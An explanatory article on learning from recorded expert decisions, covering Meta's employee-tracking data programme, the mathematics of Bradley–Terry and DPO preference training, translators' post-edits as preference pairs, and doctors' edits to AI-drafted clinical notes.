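# Learning from observed expert decisions and whether it reproduces their errors

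## How an expert's decision becomes a training pair

Learning from observed expert decisions means fitting a model to choices recorded as professionals made them in their work. When a translator corrects a sentence, a doctor deletes a paragraph from a clinical note, or a journal editor accepts one paper and rejects another, each leaves a record that a developer can use as training data. Psychologists fitted simple formulas to clinicians' judgements decades before language models, and developers now train language models on similar records. Such data are attractive because experts already produce them in large quantities, in work where their decisions have consequences. But experts make mistakes, and a model that fits their decisions closely may reproduce their mistakes as well as their skill.

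In April 2026 Meta began to collect records of this kind from its own staff. Citing Reuters, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that software on US employees' work computers would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a designated list of applications and websites. Meta wanted examples of small skills that its models lacked, such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using a keyboard shortcut, and it told employees that their ordinary work would supply them. Its longer-term aim was to build agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote in a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* that agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them.

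In a leaked recording of a staff meeting on 30 April, a speaker explains the choice of teachers. Common Dreams (2026) identifies the speaker as Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, though NDTV calls the clip purported. The speaker says that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees are on average considerably more intelligent than the people a company can hire to perform tasks for training. This reasoning assumes that more intelligent people produce better training data.

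The programme, named the Model Capability Initiative, ran for about two months. Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reported that the company halted collection on 22 June while it investigated how sensitive staff data, reportedly including private conversations and performance data, had become readable to everyone at Meta. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that, as of 15 September, Meta had suspended the programme but not cancelled it, would make participation optional if it came back, and had not disclosed whether it had trained any model on the recordings.

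It is therefore unknown what the recordings would have taught a model, but the design is still instructive because each of Meta's recording rules determined what could enter the data. The software recorded activity only in approved applications. Platformer explains that privacy law and worker protections kept it from running in Europe. Employees used the pause button to leave out work such as handling a visa document or a medical bill, and an optional programme would record volunteers. These rules create selection effects, which are distortions that arise because someone's earlier choice determines which cases, options or outcomes enter the data. Even if every recorded click were correct, the data would still contain little about how careful people handle sensitive papers.

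### Decisions, demonstrations and comparisons

An observed decision is one a person would have made anyway, whereas a demonstration is a task performed so that a model can learn from it. Meta's plans included both. In the leaked recording, the speaker describes having engineers build tools or solve tasks to teach a model to code, which would be demonstration. An employee who files an expense claim while the software runs in the background is making observed decisions, because she would file it anyway to get her money back.

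Some data fall between the two. Roytburg also mentions a report that OpenAI, working through the training-data firm Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, after removing confidential material. The contractors had made those files for an employer, so the choices in them are observed decisions. But the contractors later chose which files to upload, and they presumably left out their worst work.

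A paid rater's comparison differs from a professional's decision at work. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a language model writes two responses to a prompt and a rater indicates which is better. The rater sees both options and has no stake in the answer. The researcher decides which options to show and can choose them at random. A professional usually knows far more about the case and has to live with the result, but the options are not randomised.

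Without randomisation, the effect of a choice is confused with the reason for it. Frauen and colleagues illustrate this with a router, a program that sends each user's query to one of several language models. If the router sends hard queries to the large model, that model may do worse in the logs than the small one because its queries were harder. Records of professionals have the same problem. A surgeon who takes the most difficult patients can have the worst results in the hospital, and a model that learned from outcomes alone would learn not to operate as she does.

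### Where the rejected option comes from

Preference optimisation trains a model to favour some options over others. Each training item, called a preference pair, is a triplet (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is the context, y⁺ the chosen option and y⁻ the rejected one. When a paid rater compares two responses to a prompt, the prompt is x, the response the rater prefers is y⁺ and the other is y⁻. A demonstration supplies only x and y⁺. This is enough for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given outputs, but developers need to find a y⁻ before they can use the demonstration for preference optimisation.

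The difficulty varies from one observed decision to the next. Suppose an employee marks a support ticket "Urgent" from a dropdown with five entries. The context is the ticket and whatever else was on the screen, the chosen option is "Urgent", and the four entries she didn't choose yield four preference pairs. Even here, treating those four entries as rejected slightly overstates the evidence, because we can't tell from a click log whether she weighed "High" against "Urgent" or never looked at the rest of the list. If she had set the priority with a keyboard shortcut, the screen might have shown no alternatives.

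Experts' work often supplies a rejected option. An editor declines some submissions and accepts others, although these are different papers rather than different answers to one question. When a professional corrects a machine-written draft, the draft can serve as y⁻ and the corrected text, called the post-edit, as y⁺. Translators produce such pairs every day.

Many records contain no rejected alternative. A lawyer wrote a clause and the client signed the contract, without anyone considering a different clause. A developer who wants pairs must then create y⁻. The developer can have a language model write its own clause for the same contract, damage the lawyer's clause by deleting a condition or changing a date, or borrow a clause from a different contract. In all these cases, the label "rejected" records only where the text came from. Nobody read the model's clause and turned it down, and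 it will sometimes be better than the lawyer's. The pair will still mark it as worse, so an expert's error can enter the training data as the preferred clause even though no expert compared the two.

### The Bradley–Terry model and direct preference optimisation

To learn from triplets, a developer needs an assumption that connects a choice between two options to some property of each. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option y in context x a score r(x, y), and it assumes that the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

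P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score in a context changes nothing, so only the differences between scores within a context matter. Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the triplets. All logarithms here are natural.

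For some years developers of language models did this in two stages. They fitted a separate reward model to supply the scores, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring text, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate model. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to output y in context x, π₀(y | x) for the probability under a frozen copy from before training (the reference model), and β for the strength of the penalty on drift. The model that best trades reward against drift has a known form: π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the score gives

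r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

That last term is the same for both options of a pair, so it vanishes on subtraction. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for one triplet:

loss = −log σ( β · log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ).

Each inner logarithm is a log-ratio, which is positive if training has made an output more probable than it was under the reference model and negative if less probable. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen option's log-ratio relative to the rejected option's.

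If β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the chosen clause has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected clause one of −3, the chosen clause is about 7.4 times as probable as it was originally (e² ≈ 7.4) and the rejected clause about a twentieth as probable (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The margin inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The implied probability that the chosen clause is preferred is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

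Now suppose the lawyer had erred and the labels were reversed. With the same model, the margin would be −0.5, the probability 0.38 and the loss 0.97. A pair changes the model in proportion to one minus the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. That quantity is 0.38 with the original labels and 0.62 with the labels reversed. Pairs on which the model disagrees with the expert therefore change it most, which is desirable when the expert is right but not when the expert has made a mistake.

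DPO can also exaggerate a majority preference. Suppose 70 percent of experts prefer clause A to clause B in the same context and the rest prefer B. Supervised fine-tuning on their choices, if it reaches the minimum of its loss, gives a model that writes A 70 percent of the time. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when σ(margin) = 0.7, which requires a margin of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Since β is 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by about 8.5, so the odds of A over B must grow by a factor of nearly 4,800 relative to the reference model. Training that stops early will move the odds less, but DPO with a small β still tends to eliminate a minority's choices, whereas supervised fine-tuning tends to preserve them in proportion. Eliminating them helps if the majority was right and does harm if it was wrong.

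### What the learned score measures

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every option has a latent score, so r(x, y) is naturally read as an option's quality. But Frauen and colleagues point out that real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) instead assume no true scores and work out what the fitted score must be from the triplets as collected.

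Their answer is simplest when the process behind the data draws y⁺ and y⁻ independently once the context is fixed. Let p₊(y | x) be the probability that y turns up as the chosen option and p₋(y | x) the probability that it turns up as the rejected one. Take two options, a and b. The triplet with a chosen and b rejected has probability p₊(a) · p₋(b), and the triplet with their places exchanged has probability p₊(b) · p₋(a). So the chance that a is the chosen member, given that the pair consists of a and b, is

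p₊(a) p₋(b) / (p₊(a) p₋(b) + p₊(b) p₋(a)) = σ( log(p₊(a)/p₋(a)) − log(p₊(b)/p₋(b)) ).

If chosen options are drawn independently from one distribution, p₊, and rejected options from another, p₋, the resulting preferences exactly follow a Bradley–Terry model with score r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)), up to an arbitrary constant. Pukdee and colleagues prove this and a partial converse, that whenever a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences in a dataset, some independent process of this kind would have produced the same preferences. They add that developers can deliberately meet the independence condition by drawing chosen options from a "good" generator and rejected ones from a "bad" one.

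The fitted score measures how much more often an option occurs among the chosen than among the rejected. Whether that reflects quality depends on how the two groups were produced. In the lawyers' case, the chosen options are the clauses they signed and the rejected ones are a language model's. To use invented numbers, if 60 percent of the lawyers' clauses and 5 percent of the model's contain the phrase "for the avoidance of doubt", then, judged on that feature alone, a clause with the phrase scores log(0.60/0.05) ≈ 2.5 and a clause without it scores log(0.40/0.95) ≈ −0.9. The phrase may add nothing to the contract, but it distinguishes the lawyers' clauses from the model's very well. If 10 percent of the clauses in both groups contain an ambiguous date, that defect scores log 1 = 0, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. If 10 percent of the lawyers' clauses cite a repealed statute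 out of habit, against 2 percent of the model's, the outdated citation scores log 5 ≈ 1.6. Training on these pairs then rewards the error, even though 90 percent of the lawyers' clauses don't contain it.

Combining the two formulas shows how far a model would go in that direction. At the minimum of the DPO loss, π is proportional to π₀ · (p₊/p₋) raised to the power 1/β. If the rejected clauses come from the reference model itself, p₋ equals π₀. With β = 1, the trained model then reproduces p₊, the lawyers' habits, and cites the repealed statute in 10 percent of clauses, as they do. With β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the model cites the statute in practically every clause. This is the extreme case, with unlimited data, a perfectly flexible model and training carried all the way to the minimum. But it shows that how often a model repeats an expert's error depends on the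 source of the rejected options and the value of β, both of which a developer controls, as well as on how often the error appears in the data.

In records of real work, the chosen and rejected texts are often not independent. A corrected draft, for example, depends on the original sentence by sentence. Pukdee and colleagues have a weaker result for data in general. Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose implied preferences are closest to those in the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions), with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data. Pairs that are never compared get no weight, so the guarantee does not cover them. If no expert in the record chose between a long accurate answer and a short misleading one, the model's preference between the two comes from extrapolation.

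According to the same analysis, the number of comparisons a learner needs depends on the margin, or how decisively the data favour one option of a pair over the other, and on connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the options together. Observed decisions can be poor in both respects. Professionals split on close choices, which makes the margin small, and the choices that arise in their work are not selected to link the options together.

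### Random error, shared error and private information

A record can depart from the right answer, or seem to, in several ways, and they have very different consequences for training.

Random error varies from expert to expert or from day to day. A teacher who marks forty essays in an evening will mark the last few about a grade higher or lower than she would have in the morning. Such mistakes tend to cancel in an average. Suppose that teachers pick the better of two essays four times in five and err at random the rest of the time. The fitted scores will differ by log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 in favour of the better essay, and a model that always picks the higher score will be right about that pair every time, even though each teacher is right only four times in five. Random error mostly increases the amount of data needed. If teachers were right only 55 percent of the time, the difference would shrink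 to 0.2, and it would take many more comparisons to establish which essay was better.

A shared error is a mistake that most experts make in the same direction. Recipe writers have long understated how many minutes onions need to caramelise, so a cook who averages a hundred recipes will get a precise figure that is too low. Collecting more data does not help. Frauen and colleagues note that, without unbiased human labels, extra judgements from an automated judge biased toward long responses only refine "the biased estimate". In a preference dataset, a shared error makes p₊ larger than p₋ for the wrong option, and no one can tell it from a shared insight using the triplets alone.

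Private information consists of facts that the expert used in deciding but the record leaves out. A mechanic takes a car for a test drive, hears a rattle and replaces a wheel bearing, but writes down only the mileage and the customer's complaint. Suppose a hundred cars have the same mileage and complaint, and thirty of them rattle. She replaces the bearing in only those thirty and is right about all hundred. In her log, cars that look identical are treated differently. The most accurate single prediction a model trained on the log can make for these cars is to leave the bearing alone, so it gets thirty wrong that she got right. Someone reading the log might also think she was inconsistent.

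Experts may disagree because of random error or because one of them has private information. A dissenting doctor, for example, may have been tired or may have examined the patient. Experts may also agree because they share an error, so the number who agree is limited evidence that a decision is correct. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the decisions, such as a later outcome, a second opinion from someone with the full file, or a fact that a computer can check. Outcomes can also be missing in a biased way. This is the selective labels problem, familiar from bail decisions, where the outcome is visible only if the expert decided one way.

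Any set of recorded decisions raises four questions. What did the record capture, and did it include the source of the rejected options? What did the expert know that the record omitted, and what did the selection of cases remove? Which experts disagreed, and did the developer average their choices, keep only the majority's or discard the contested cases? Which of the experts' errors did the trained model reproduce when someone checked it against a standard other than the experts' own choices?

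## Translators' corrections as preference pairs

Much professional translation now starts from a machine's draft, which a human translator corrects before publication. Each correction also produces a preference pair, with the corrected version as the chosen text and the draft as the rejected one.

The pair also looks trustworthy. A paid rater who compares two finished translations may find one more fluent and the other more faithful, and has to weigh these qualities against each other. Kreutzer and colleagues found in 2018 that raters agreed less when they ranked pairs of machine translations than when they scored each one on a five-point scale. A post-editor avoids this problem because she starts with one text and writes the second to improve on it. Berger, Exel and colleagues argued in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) that this makes post-edits reliable preferences "by construction".

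Companies had usually discarded the draft. If they trained on the post-edit at all, they used it as a target for supervised fine-tuning. Berger and colleagues kept both the draft and the post-edit.

### Fine-tuning first, preferences second

Their data came from two public collections of source sentences, drafts and post-edits, with 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian examples from Microsoft Office. Editors had changed 94 percent of the German drafts but only 43 percent of the Russian ones. An unedited draft gives no preference because the chosen and rejected texts are identical.

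In these data the post-edit is always the preferred text. The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two texts' log-ratios widens, so it sets no limit on the gap. Berger and colleagues therefore used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that penalises any departure from a fixed gap of 1/(2β). They also tried a combined loss that adds supervised fine-tuning to IPO. They applied these methods to Tower Base, an open multilingual language model, and scored the output with XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that rates translations on a scale up to 100.

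| Text scored | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts in the data | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Human post-edits | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower Base, untrained | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Combined loss | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| Fine-tuning, then combined loss | 97.57 | 94.76 |

Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation worked best. The Russian results show why. Tower Base often translated the instruction into Russian and ignored the sentence it was meant to translate, so both the draft and the post-edit were improbable outputs. IPO changed their relative probability, but a post-edit can become more probable than the draft and still be too improbable for the model to produce. Fine-tuning first made the post-edits probable, and preference optimisation then raised their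 probability relative to the drafts.

The two-stage models also scored above the human post-edits they had learned from. This could happen if random errors in the post-edits cancelled out in training, but a neural network assigned the scores and no human compared the texts.

Supervised fine-tuning alone tends to make the drafts more probable along with the post-edits, because a draft and its post-edit share most of their words. In the Russian data, it raised the drafts' probability more than the post-edits', although the model was not trained on the drafts. Tower Base gave the post-edit the higher probability in 57.8 percent of the German test pairs. Fine-tuning raised this to 61.7 percent, and fine-tuning followed by IPO raised it to 69.9 percent.

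### Several valid terms

A company's terminology dictionary often lists many translations for one word. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary with 27 German equivalents for the English word "transfer", including *Übertragung* for data and *Übergabe* for goods. From several years of in-house post-edits, Berger and colleagues extracted 123,518 examples in which the draft used one dictionary term and the editor replaced it with another.

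Supervised fine-tuning on the post-edits raised the share of test terms that matched the editor's choice from 36.1 to 53.7 percent. The fine-tuned model used some valid dictionary term 94.4 percent of the time, so most of its remaining mistakes were valid terms in the wrong place. In 34.4 percent of cases, it produced the term that the editor had removed from the old system's draft. Further training, which combined supervised and preference losses and gave extra weight to the words of the term, raised the match to 56.3 percent, a statistically significant but small gain. GPT-4.1, without this training, matched the editor 43.5 percent of the time, and only 37.1 percent when its prompt included the dictionary entries.

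Matching the editor is an imperfect measure of correctness, because editors choose different terms and another editor might have kept the draft's word. The training examples also have a selection effect, because they leave out every sentence in which an editor accepted the draft's term. A common term can therefore appear many times as a mistake and never as an accepted choice.

### What editors leave in

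When an editor changes a phrase, she probably thinks it is wrong. Leaving a phrase alone is weaker evidence that it is right. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, annotated 24 machine-translated abstracts on language technology that two groups had corrected. One group was four people from the translation field, including students and professors, and the other was researchers in language technology. Of the 433 passages annotated in the translation group's texts, 131 (30 percent) were machine errors that the editors had left in place. Another 33 were errors they had replaced with different errors, and 26 were correct passages they had made worse. For the researchers, who knew the subject, the corresponding figure for errors left in place was only 14 percent, but they made correct passages worse about as often.

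Overlooked errors and errors introduced by the editor affect training differently. An overlooked error appears in both the draft and the post-edit. Preference optimisation compares the two texts, so the error's effect largely cancels, and it cancels exactly if the error comes before the first change. Supervised fine-tuning trains on the post-edit alone, so it teaches the overlooked error as part of the target. An error that the editor introduced appears only in the post-edit, and both methods reward it.

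A poor draft can also make the correction worse. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, reasoned that a machine's draft primes the translator, so the finished text keeps some traces of the system's output. In the translation group that Minder and colleagues studied, weaker drafts led to weaker post-edits, but the group had only four people, too few to be conclusive.

How much an editor changes depends on the person and the software as well as on the draft. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professionals corrected machine translations of the same English documents, 12 working in Italian and 12 in Dutch. Without assistance, the Italian translators changed about 5 percent of the text and the Dutch translators about 14 percent. Highlighting suspected errors more than doubled the editing in Italian but reduced it by about a third in Dutch. Some translators were also much more likely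 than others to leave a sentence unchanged.

The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as an inverted number or a negated statement, and translators who saw highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of them. Post-edits were generally better than the drafts, which supports using them as preferences. But a translator may leave a sentence unedited because the draft was good, because they tolerated a flaw, or because they missed an error, and these cases look the same in the log.

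### A target, a pair or a cost

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) jointly analyses three ways to train a model on user edits. If an assistant drafts an email y and the user edits it into y′, a developer can use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to copy y′. The developer can instead treat the two texts as a preference pair, with y′ chosen and y rejected, and apply DPO. The third option is reinforcement learning with a penalty for how much the user changed, which trains the model to produce drafts that need less editing.

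To compare these readings, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user who receives draft y in context x turns it into y′. Let π\* be the ideal model, which best trades a low editing cost against drift from the original model π₀. The balance equation is then

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x).

For example, if the ideal model would sign an email "Kind regards" three times as often as "Cheers", then users must change "Cheers" to "Kind regards" three times as readily as they make the opposite change.

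This leads back to the Bradley–Terry model. A pair that contains y and y′ can arise in two ways: the original model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the model wrote y′ and the user changed it to y. With x omitted, the probability that y′ is the chosen text is

π₀(y) q(y′ | y) / (π₀(y) q(y′ | y) + π₀(y′) q(y | y′)) = σ((c(y) − c(y′)) / β),

where c(y) is the expected editing cost of y. The right-hand side follows from the balance equation and from the form of the ideal model, which is proportional to π₀ · e^(−c/β). DPO on edits therefore has a justification even though the user wrote one text by altering the other.

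The balance equation can fail because, like the Bradley–Terry model, it rules out circular preferences, which might arise at an agency where each editor has a favourite term. Even when it holds, "ideal" is defined only by how much users change in a text, so an error that no user notices isn't counted. A model could minimise these changes perfectly and still make that error in every email.

Misra and colleagues also assume that, from any draft, the user has at least some probability γ of producing the best possible text. One round of editing then shrinks the distance between the drafts and the ideal to at most 1 − γ of what it was. If γ is 0.2, the edited texts may still be four-fifths as far from the ideal as the drafts were. When users make only partial improvements, a model that copies their edits can remain as far from the ideal as the edits are, and more data will not close the gap.

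Treating corrections as preference pairs works even when the edits are only partial improvements, because it requires only that the edit improve the text. But it depends on the balance equation and on data that cover the relevant comparisons. Learning from cost does not need the balance equation, but it works best when the cost is simple to predict and the original model already produces good texts often enough for the data to include them.

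Misra and colleagues tested the target and pair readings on simulated users, using a language model that edited summaries and emails to fit a hidden list of preferences. A "strong" user enforced the whole list, and a "weak" user enforced only some of it at a time. Models were trained on one type of user and then tested with a strong user, and the researchers measured the editing still needed as a fraction of the draft's length. On summaries, this fraction was about 0.95 for the untrained model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.54 after training on strong users but only to 0.93 after training on weak ones, as the theory predicts.

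On summaries, DPO scored 0.83 after training on weak users' edits and 1.08 after training on strong users' edits (lower is better), which was worse than no training. Its models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Adding the two losses gave much better summary scores, 0.36 with weak users and 0.21 with strong ones. On emails, DPO alone did best, scoring 0.34 in both cases. The simulated users made incomplete edits but not deliberately wrong ones, so the experiment does not test whether models reproduce users' errors.

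### Corrections of an outdated system

Post-edits become less useful when the model changes. Amazon's translation service processes millions of segments a month and cannot afford new corrections whenever it adopts a better model, so its existing corrections are of older systems' drafts. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) calls these stale preferences. A post-edit is stale if it is better than the current model's own translation on a few aspects of quality, such as style, but worse on most others.

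Dhaipule and colleagues compared 24,220 English–Hindi post-edits with the old system's drafts and with translations by a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. They measured the differences by edit rate, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another divided by the length of the text. The post-edits differed from the old drafts by an average edit rate of 0.426 and from the new translations by 0.517. The post-edit was closer to the old draft in 55.3 percent of segments and closer to the new translation in 23.7 percent.

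This is a selection effect. The translator corrected the old system's draft instead of translating the sentence afresh. Her post-edit may be the best text she could get by lightly editing a weak draft, and still be worse than what the newer model writes unaided. The edit rates do not prove that it is worse, since a text can resemble an old draft and be excellent. Dhaipule and colleagues don't report quality scores for the post-edits, so the evidence that they made poor targets comes from the results of training on them.

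Their method, stale preference optimisation (StalePO), uses the post-edit y⁺, the old draft y⁻ and a third text, y₀, which the new model wrote for the same source before training. With the context omitted, the loss is

loss = σ(s(y⁺)) − σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)) + λ · max(0, log(π₀(y₀) / π(y₀))),

where s(y) = β · (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + α · D(y)).

Like DPO, the term −σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)) rewards a wide margin between the scores of the post-edit and the draft. The DPO loss depends only on this margin, so DPO may make an inferior post-edit more probable. The first term, σ(s(y⁺)), counteracts this by penalising a high score for the post-edit. For example, a post-edit at 1 and a draft at −1 have the same margin of 2 as a post-edit at −1 and a draft at −3, so the DPO loss is 0.13 for both pairs. The first two terms of StalePO give 0.73 − 0.88 = −0.15 for the higher-scoring pair and 0.27 − 0.88 = −0.61 for the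 lower-scoring one. Since training minimises the loss, it tends to make both texts less probable, especially the draft.

If both texts become less probable, other texts must become more probable, and the model could get worse. The term multiplied by λ, called the anchor, guards against this. If the model's earlier translation y₀ becomes less probable than it was, the anchor adds a penalty equal to the fall in its log-probability; otherwise it adds nothing.

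At each position in y, D(y) measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's and the trained model's probabilities for the next token (a word or word fragment), then adds up the results. Changes at different positions can cancel out and leave the probability of the whole text the same, but they still increase D(y). Dhaipule and colleagues included this term to keep the model from concentrating its probability on a few tokens.

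For Hindi, they kept only post-edits that made the language more conversational or tidied the punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged 5,000 test segments in seven categories. The table shows the change in pass rates from the untrained model, in percentage points. Amazon does not disclose the rates themselves.

| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on post-edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
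| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| StalePO without D(y) | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
| StalePO, judged by translators | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |

DPO had no measurable effect. Copying the post-edits improved fluency but barely improved style, although Dhaipule and colleagues had selected the data largely for style. StalePO raised the share of segments that passed all seven checks by 14.9 points, and professional translators who judged 2,000 of the segments found a gain of 13.8 points. *StalePO* presents the method's three components as jointly necessary, but two of them, the downward pressure and the anchor, achieved half the gain without the third, the token-level term. On English–Turkish, with unfiltered post-edits, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2, but no human checked these results.

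Accuracy fell in both Hindi evaluations. Amazon's style guide calls for everyday loanwords instead of formal Sanskrit-derived vocabulary, and the trained model simplified its language where it should not have. According to the translators' annotations, most of the loss came from minor untranslated passages. A plausible cause is that the filter had removed post-edits that made a translation more formal, so the model learned to make translations less formal but not where the editors would have stopped.

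Comparing the translations with the post-edits would have hidden the improvement. BLEU, a score based on the word sequences a translation shares with a reference text, here the post-edits, rose from 37.4 to 45.8 after supervised fine-tuning and fell to 36.4 after StalePO. A test of agreement with experts' past decisions gives a higher score to the model that copies those decisions, even if another model translates better.

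StalePO is meant for post-edits that are better than the model's translations in some respects and worse in others. The model should imitate post-edits that are better in every respect, and it has nothing to learn from those that are worse in every respect.

### Learning the source instead of the quality

In a set of post-edits, the human's text is always chosen over the machine's, so a model can satisfy the training objective by learning to tell human text from machine text. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied this problem in data written by two language models. Under the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, a developer needs no judge to rank answers from a large and a small model in the same family, and always marks the large model's answer as chosen.

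Consider a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bold type. Let p₊ be the share of chosen answers that contain it and p₋ the share of rejected ones. Someone who guesses the chosen answer from this feature alone, and flips a coin when both answers or neither have it, will be right with probability

1/2 + |p₊ − p₋| / 2.

If the large model uses bold type in 80 percent of its answers and the small one in 30 percent, the guess is right 75 percent of the time. Collecting more answers from the same two models doesn't change this figure. As with the lawyers' stock phrase, where the score was log(p₊/p₋), training rewards whatever distinguishes the two sources. An overall average can also hide the problem. If the large model uses more bold type in mathematics and less in programming, the differences may cancel across the dataset, but a model trained on the data can still exploit the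 difference within each subject.

Curci and colleagues took an existing preference dataset, in which a language model had judged answers from many models, and generated new answers to the same prompts with a single pair of models, one large and one small. Training on the original data improved the average benchmark score of all six models they trained, but training on answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B lowered it for three of them. Data from four other pairs, tested on some of the same models, also did worse on average than the original data. Yet during training, the models picked out the chosen answer about 27 percent more accurately in the single-pair data than in the original.

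Curci and colleagues then gave a simple classifier only the formatting of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold type and numbered lists. It scored 83 percent at separating chosen from rejected answers for one pair of generators and 100 percent for another, where chance is 50 percent. The shortcut was therefore available, but the researchers did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so they have not proved that it caused the poor results.

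They tested a remedy by drawing answers from nine models in three tiers of ability, so that models in the middle tier wrote the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others. Compared with single pairs, the average gain grew from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one trained model, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third, but it did not grow for the fourth. All four results were still below those from the original, judged data.

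Curci and colleagues derive their formula for answers written independently, but it also holds for post-edits, which depend on the draft. The guess beats chance by half the difference between the share of pairs in which only the chosen text has the feature and the share in which only the rejected text has it. That difference equals p₊ − p₋ whether or not the texts are independent. An editor's reliance on the draft even helps, because most features of the draft survive into the post-edit, which keeps the two shares close. The features whose shares still differ are the ones editors regularly change, whether to correct a mistake or out of habit.

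Corrections from many translators and several translation systems would dilute individual habits. But the correction is always preferred to the draft in post-edits, so the data would still lack a source that is sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, as the middle tier was. A second translator who revises the post-edits and sometimes restores the draft's wording would produce pairs with such a source.

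## Doctors' edits to notes drafted by AI

Doctors often correct an AI-drafted note using facts that the model never received, whereas a translator correcting a draft has the same source sentence as the model. Many doctors now use an ambient scribe, a program that records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then edits and signs. If the laboratory phones after the visit to report a potassium level of 5.9, the doctor adds the figure to the note. The edit is correct and necessary, but a model trained to write the edited note from the conversation alone has no source for the figure.

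The model can still learn how often such notes contain a potassium level and which levels are common. Suppose doctors add a potassium level to 40 percent of notes of a certain kind. If supervised fine-tuning reaches the minimum of its loss, the model will also write a potassium level in 40 percent of these notes, with high, normal and low values in realistic proportions. Its notes will resemble the doctors' notes as a group, but the level for any one patient will be made up. The model learns to fabricate because the doctors had information that it lacks, even though no doctor made a mistake.

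Doctors add a great deal to these drafts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) counted 165,939 inserted sentences in 62,811 sections of real notes, about 2.6 per section, along with 216,199 deleted and 52,542 replaced sentences. Some insertions restore things the patient said and the scribe missed, which a developer would want the model to learn. In the finished note, a restored detail looks the same as a fact from outside the model's input, so the developer has to check the input to tell them apart.

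### Edits that the input does not support

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Actionable Feedback*, using 30,000 anonymised encounters from a scribe in commercial use, covering more than 50 specialties across the United States. They looked at the section of the note with the doctor's diagnosis and plan. A language model flagged 57 percent of the notes as containing at least one edit that the input did not support. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 notes by hand and confirmed the problem in 80 percent of them. Multiplying the two figures gives 45.6 percent, the basis for the paper's estimate of "over 45%". With only 20 notes reviewed, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to just over half, and the estimate doesn't allow for notes that the language model wrongly cleared.

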